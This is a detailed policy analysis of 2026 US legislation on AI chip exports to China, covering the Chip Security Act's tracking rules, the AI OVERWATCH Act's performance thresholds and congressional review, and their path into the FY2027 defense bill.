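The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill on March 26, 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the Super Micro indictment a week earlier had given the effort new urgency. The rewrite gave Commerce more time and more choice than the original, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes the new provisions at length.

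| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty of Commerce | Require location verification | Require a mechanism that reliably detects illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Deadline for that duty | 180 days | One year |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Action after the study | Commerce "shall" require those it finds appropriate within two years | Commerce "may" require them within two years |

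The most important change is to the main duty. The original let Commerce choose the technique, as long as it verified location. The March version lists several acceptable mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" and signals from the chip itself. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists company attestations among the options. Commerce could satisfy the law with just one of these mechanisms, even the least demanding.

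Audits can work well if they are unannounced, but Rehman points out that "periodic" audits don't have to be. With enough notice, a company could move chips before the auditors arrived. The Super Micro indictment, if prosecutors prove its allegations, shows that inspectors also need to test whether the machines work.

The change from "shall" to "may" is easier to defend. The stronger mechanisms in the 2025 bill included checking what a chip was computing and altering the functions of stolen chips, and Congress had little evidence about how well they worked. The 2025 bill also let Commerce avoid requiring any mechanism by finding none appropriate, though the new text lets it decline to require even one it finds appropriate. If Commerce did require one, the requirement could come four years after enactment, compared with three under the 2025 bill.

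Rehman suspects that the chip industry won the longer deadlines. Huizenga said that industry feedback and the administration's technical help had improved the bill, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The sponsors had already extended the deadline from 180 days to one year by July 2025, according to the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). An amendment from that August, also published by the House Rules Committee (2025), kept the longer deadline but still called for location verification, so the sponsors dropped that requirement later.

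After the committee vote, a version dated June 28, 2026, from the House Rules Committee (2026) kept the one-year duty to detect diversion but replaced "to the maximum extent practicable" with a different qualification. In early December, the bill was one of three chip measures that lawmakers wanted to add to the annual defense bill. If the final text follows the March version, Commerce will have to act within a year but will still largely decide what to do.

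### Back doors, cost and foreign trust

Nvidia's main public objection was about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building back doors (hidden ways into a device) and kill switches (ways to disable it remotely) into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. He accepted optional software that the customer controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

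A location check only requires the chip to sign a number, so it needs no back door or kill switch. But Reber had some reason to worry about the 2025 bill, which required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. According to FDD Action, the March version bars required mechanisms from affecting how chips function. This removes much of the objection, though any new firmware can contain flaws an attacker could use. The 2025 bill ordered a study of new vulnerabilities only for the later, stronger mechanisms, but the first requirement needed one too.

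Chinese regulators used the proposals against Nvidia when they summoned the company over the H20 in July 2025. They cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and asked Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The summons shows that even a proposed mandate can give a foreign government a pretext to discourage purchases. It is weaker evidence that customers would otherwise have bought the chips, because Beijing also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. In July 2026, Beijing attacked the Chip Security Act and two other bills as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

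Customers in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia matter more to this argument, since the 2025 bill covered chips going to any foreign country. Some may not want an American company or agency to know where their hardware is. The sponsors wrote that better security could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partners. That would be a reasonable exchange for a data center in Malaysia that now struggles to get a license, but a British buyer who can already get chips easily would gain little.

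The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America's account of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Foster co-wrote the bill and has an interest in this account, but Nvidia's products support it.

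### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence tool in December 2025 and made it generally available for free by May 2026. The tool uses data from servers and communication delays to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use the records in BIS audits. Installation was optional at first, which fitted Reber's distinction between optional software and built-in controls.

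On November 30, 2026, the day before Huang faced House investigators, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer. Bloomberg's reporters called the overhaul a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

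Nvidia's requirement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible or that foreign customers will never accept it. It is weaker evidence that tracking catches smugglers. The tracking tool covered more than 100,000 data center chips in late November, fewer than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 alone. The requirement applies to cloud companies, so it might not cover a front company that buys servers from a reseller and claims to use them itself. Nvidia can also drop the requirement once the congressional hearings end, and AMD doesn't have to follow it.

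### A mandate or more money for enforcement

BIS could already require location checks as a license condition. The act would make them mandatory and set a deadline. Moolenaar argued that the bill would advance President Trump's AI Action Plan. Opponents can reasonably ask why Congress should not instead fund more investigators and let them choose the method.

BIS needs more money. The administration requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, more than double the agency's 2025 budget. Avellar and Grunewald argue that even this would not be enough, partly because the agency's technology is out of date, and they prefer checks that companies can run themselves. The guilty plea in Texas shows that investigators can win cases under current law. But the shipments in that case began in 2024, and in the Super Micro case prosecutors brought charges long after many of the servers had allegedly left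 for China. More inspectors might have shortened those delays, but they could not have visited every data center each month, whereas a landmark server can query every connected chip daily.

The evidence supports a narrow mandate requiring a technical location check on newly exported data center chips and reports of any failures. The cost is low, Nvidia already runs a similar system, and smuggling is serious even by the lower estimates. Commerce should remain free to change the technique as smugglers adapt. The evidence does not yet support requiring mechanisms that alter how a chip works, so the committee was right to make stronger measures optional. But it gave up too much by letting Commerce substitute periodic audits for a location check, because audits depend on inspectors that BIS lacks.

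A mandate would also give BIS more work. The agency would have to investigate each chip that stopped responding or responded too slowly, often by visiting the site, and the 2025 bill provided no money for that.

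## The AI OVERWATCH Act and related bills: performance limits and review by Congress

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep deciding which chips to license for China. Under other bills, Congress would make part of that decision. The SAFE Chips Act would freeze approvals at their existing level for a fixed period. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the strongest chips and require officials to justify to Congress sales of weaker ones. In December 2026, lawmakers were about to add a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defense bill.

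### A licensing freeze and a rule for rented chips

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act (Secure and Feasible Exports) on December 4, 2025. The bill would have barred Commerce, for at least 30 months, from licensing chips to China, Russia and other adversaries that were more powerful than those it had already approved for them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025). The most powerful Nvidia chip approved for China at the time was the H20, so the bill would have blocked the H200, which Trump cleared for sale there four days later.

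The Remote Access Security Act deals with Chinese companies that rent chips they cannot buy. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored it, and the House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. ECRA covers exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS had long treated the rental of computing power as a service outside its controls. Lawler's bill would add remote access to what BIS may control, but would not require BIS to control any particular rental. Unlike the other bills, it would therefore widen the executive's discretion. BIS issued its own remote access rule in November 2026 under existing law, so the bill would now mainly protect that rule if a cloud company challenged BIS's authority in court.

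### Which chips the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act as H.R. 6875 on December 18, 2025, ten days after the H200 announcement. His original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), had only one class of chip and no lasting ban. On January 21 the committee approved a stricter version, 42 to 2. That version would have banned sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

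Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced their own bill, S. 4456, on April 30, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has two classes of data center chip:

- **Covered chips** have a TPP of at least 4,800, or a lower TPP with a high performance density, or fast memory or connections. BIS could license them for Chinese buyers after certifying several things to Congress.
- **Restricted chips** have a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 21. BIS would have to deny every license, and the president could not waive the ban.

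The rules would apply to any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, so a Chinese company could not avoid them by taking delivery in Malaysia.

Nvidia's published specifications show where its chips fall. The bit length behind each TPP figure is 8.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Class under S. 4456 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
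| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Covered |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Covered |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Restricted |

The H20 falls below all the bill's processing thresholds, in one case by 32 points. At its performance density of about 2.9, the bill would cover it on processing power alone if its TPP were 2,400 instead of 2,368. But the bill also covers any chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the H20 has almost three times that. Bandwidth matters because a chip running a trained model spends much of its time fetching data from memory. The H200 is well below the TPP limit for restricted chips but closer to the density limit, with a density of about 19.4 against a limit of 21.

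S. 4456 is much stricter with chips that companies first market after January 1, 2026. It restricts a new chip at a TPP of 4,800, or at a lower TPP if the chip is dense enough. If Nvidia disabled part of a Blackwell to lower its TPP to 20,000 and sold the result as a new product for China, BIS would have to refuse the license even though the chip was under the 21,000 limit. This would block the method Nvidia used after 2022, when it designed chips to fit just under each new threshold.

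The stricter limit would also require BIS to refuse a new chip with a third of the H200's computing power, even though it could still license the H200 itself. The sponsors seem to have accepted this inconsistency so that the best chip China can legally buy would become outdated. The limits on new chips cover only computing power, so Nvidia could design another chip with the H20's modest computing power but much faster memory, and BIS could still license it.

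### Would the law freeze the limits?

S. 4456 would let BIS change the thresholds, but not until 24 months after the administration sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy," a plan for staying ahead of China. BIS would then have to consult the committees, update the strategy, win a majority vote of an interagency committee and find that the change would not harm national security. If the bill became law in December 2026 and the strategy followed a month later, BIS could not change a threshold until January 2029, the month Trump's term ends.

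The complaint about frozen limits is accurate for S. 4456, though the bill mostly prevents BIS from loosening controls. BIS could still use its general powers under ECRA to require licenses for more chips or refuse licenses for covered ones, but it could not relax the ban on restricted chips. If Chinese companies started making chips as good as Blackwell, the ban could cost American companies sales without denying China anything.

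The version that Banks got into the Senate's defense bill plans in July 2026 largely avoids this problem. It bans the most advanced chips for 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks. If Trump signed it in December 2026, the ban would end around June 2028, and Congress would have to vote again to keep it. The drawback of this flexibility is that Trump could then approve Blackwell sales during his last seven months or so in office.

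### What Congress could stop

Before licensing a covered chip for a Chinese buyer, BIS would have to send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. Under S. 4456, it would then wait 30 days, or 60 if it submitted them between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is often away. BIS would have to certify that:

- the license has enforceable safeguards against the buyer helping China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, and the government has no information that the buyer has done so or will;
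- the sale will not harm the American defense industrial base, including Americans' supply of chips and memory;
- the sale will not harm America's lead over China in total installed computing power;
- the sale will not harm national security.

Taken literally, these certifications would stop most sales, because every H200 that China installs narrows the American lead a little. The Defense Department also lists Tencent, one of the ten buyers approved for the H200, as a "Chinese Military Company" (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*), so BIS could hardly say it had no information about Tencent and the military. But the officials who sign the certification may want the sale, and, as with the GAIN AI Act, courts would probably not review a doubtful certification.

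The defense bill version seems easier to satisfy. According to Banks' office, Commerce would certify that exports will not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity, violate existing controls on buyers and uses, or give unauthorized parties remote access. The office's summary does not list a certification about America's lead in computing power.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* overstated the House bill's effect in describing the bill as giving Congress ultimate control. That description is even less accurate for the Senate versions.

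| | H.R. 6875, December 2025 | House committee version, January 2026 | S. 4456, April 2026 | Defense bill version, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the strongest chips | None | At least two years | Yes, with no end date | 18 months |
| Certification to Congress for weaker chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Special procedure for blocking a sale | Yes | Yes | No | None in the sponsor's summary |
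| Existing licenses for covered chips | Canceled | Canceled | Canceled | No cancellation in the sponsor's summary |

Both House versions rely on a joint resolution of disapproval, which both chambers pass to block an executive action. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. Congress cannot avoid a possible veto by drafting the bill differently, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The Court struck down a law in that case that let one chamber cancel an executive decision.

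H.R. 6875 would make blocking a sale harder still, because Congress would have to enact the resolution within the 30-day wait. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If he took all ten before vetoing the resolution, Congress would have about 18 days left to pass it and to override the veto in both chambers.

Mast's supporters compare this procedure to the one for arms sales. FDD Action (2026) called it "the same oversight process used since 1976," although the 1976 law originally let Congress block a sale without the president's signature. Congress changed that in 1986, after *Chadha*. That year, the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto of a resolution against missile sales to Saudi Arabia. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any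 of the vetoes. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the arms-sale law, none of which has blocked a sale.

Congress has had more influence over arms sales through an informal process. The State Department usually shows planned sales to senior committee members 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, and if one of them objects, the department generally holds the sale while they negotiate. No law requires this, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee hold. Khawam doubts that the informal process would develop for chips, since the bill is meant to restrain an administration that opposes its purpose.

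The 30-day wait would still give members time to question officials and embarrass them over a bad sale. But they might have to do much of this in private, because ECRA generally keeps license applications confidential and S. 4456 does not require BIS to publish them. Members could also receive many notices, because S. 4456 would require one even for a license to export ten chips, while the arms-sale law requires notice only above certain dollar values.

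A review procedure probably would not bind a president who wanted to sell, because Congress would need two-thirds majorities within weeks to override a veto and stop a single H200 sale. A ban would bind the president, and Congress can attach a ban on Blackwell sales to a defense bill that the president wants to sign.

### Arguments for and against the bill

Banks presents his bill as support for the president, saying in July that it would "reinforce President Trump's policy." His office described it as codifying the controls in the H200 rule. Congress would have little reason to pass the bill if it did only that. Republican China hawks want a statute because policy keeps changing, and current law would not stop the administration from allowing sales of Blackwell chips to China as it did with the H200.

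Democrats more openly treat the bill as partly a check on Trump's deals. On September 23, 2026, Senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Democrats were pressing the president over his dealings with Xi. It is awkward for Banks to argue for the bill as a check on Trump, but the two parties can still vote for the same text.

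National security specialists have focused on the weakness of the H200 rule. Khawam notes that it caps shipments of each chip to China at half of the chip's American sales, which would still allow nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent. That is about twice as many as Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security concluded that officials would struggle to verify the rule's certifications, because Chinese buyers could redirect the chips once they arrived in China.

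Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that Washington should ban all AI chip exports to China. His argument also counts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let BIS keep licensing H200s if it made more certifications. If officials cannot verify how chips are used in China, sending those certifications to a congressional committee does not help. The act would do more to control Blackwell chips, because BIS would have to deny licenses for them and no one would need to verify their use.

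David Sacks opposed the House bill on grounds of presidential power. When a social media user called it an attack on Trump's authority, he replied, "Correct." This is a weak constitutional argument, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and the president's authority over chip exports comes from ECRA, which Congress wrote. Congress has also overruled presidents on technology exports before. In the defense bill for fiscal year 1999, it moved control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department because of concerns about China.

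Sacks has a better argument on policy. He thinks the United States gains more if Chinese AI systems run on American chips, because Washington then has leverage over them and Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers. A president who can offer better chips can ask for something in return, and a ban would remove that option. Khawam, who supports congressional oversight, also worries about bans. A ban reflects how lawmakers see the threat when they pass it, and it can remain after that view is outdated, since repealing a law takes as much effort as passing one. He would prefer that Congress review Blackwell sales as well.

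But Khawam's alternative works only if the administration takes congressional objections seriously, and he concedes that the sponsors probably could not assume that. Limiting the ban to 18 months also addresses most of Khawam's concern about inertia. The ban would barely constrain the president if he keeps to his stated policy of not selling Blackwells.

In the days before the January committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the bill, and two of them made the same typing error. Several claimed that the bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China, but no version of it gives any member of Congress the power to approve a sale. Mast accused Nvidia of paying for the posts, but nobody has established who did, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

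Nvidia and AMD would lose a possible market for each new generation of chips. Large American cloud companies would gain from the same license exemption for "trusted United States persons" as in the rewritten GAIN AI Act. S. 4456 would also require identity checks on customers, which matters because these companies rent chips to others.

### The 2027 defense bill

On July 14, 2026, Banks announced that the AI OVERWATCH Act would be in the Senate's version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Senators had put it in a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the bill's leaders agree on in advance. The amendment also included the MATCH Act, which would push allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chip Security Act. *Tech* (2026), a news report that Banks' office reposted, said the administration had not yet taken a public position on the three bills.

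The Senate had not adopted any of this. On the day of Banks' announcement, a motion to begin debate on the defense bill received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, because Democrats objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost. The House passed its own bill 216 to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). When Beijing criticized the three chip bills in mid-July, neither chamber had passed the proposal.

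Chip companies had months to get the provisions removed, as they had the year before. In September, Mills reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions.

The affair brought Huang before Congress, where he admitted that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. By then Nvidia had also changed its position on enforcement by accepting mandatory tracking for some of its customers. Huang's position on licensed sales had changed much less, and he defended them again the day before the Senate hearing. Afterward Banks complained that Huang "wants to sell more," according to PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026). The affair does little to show whether the United States should sell Blackwells to China.

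Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on the day of the hearing. He had not signaled support before, according to a Politico report quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His committee handles export controls in the Senate, and he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense package, and cites Bloomberg's report that negotiators could release the package within days.

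Trump could still object to the chip provisions. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that he "may have no choice but to bargain," since Congress passes a defense bill every year and he would have to veto the whole bill to stop them. He vetoed the bill for fiscal year 2021, and Congress overrode him. Congress might not be able to override another veto if the final bill is as divisive as the one the House passed in July.

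On the weekend after the hearing, Banks urged the Senate to pass the legislation without delay. He told a defense forum in California that over 60% of Americans opposed sending the country's best chips to China. The forum's own survey found a slightly lower figure, with 57% in favor of strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% against, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). A higher share, 64%, wanted chip trade policy to put military advantage ahead of American companies' sales.

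As of December 7, Congress had not passed the defense bill. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have to make the certifications, is due to appear at a congressional hearing on December 17.
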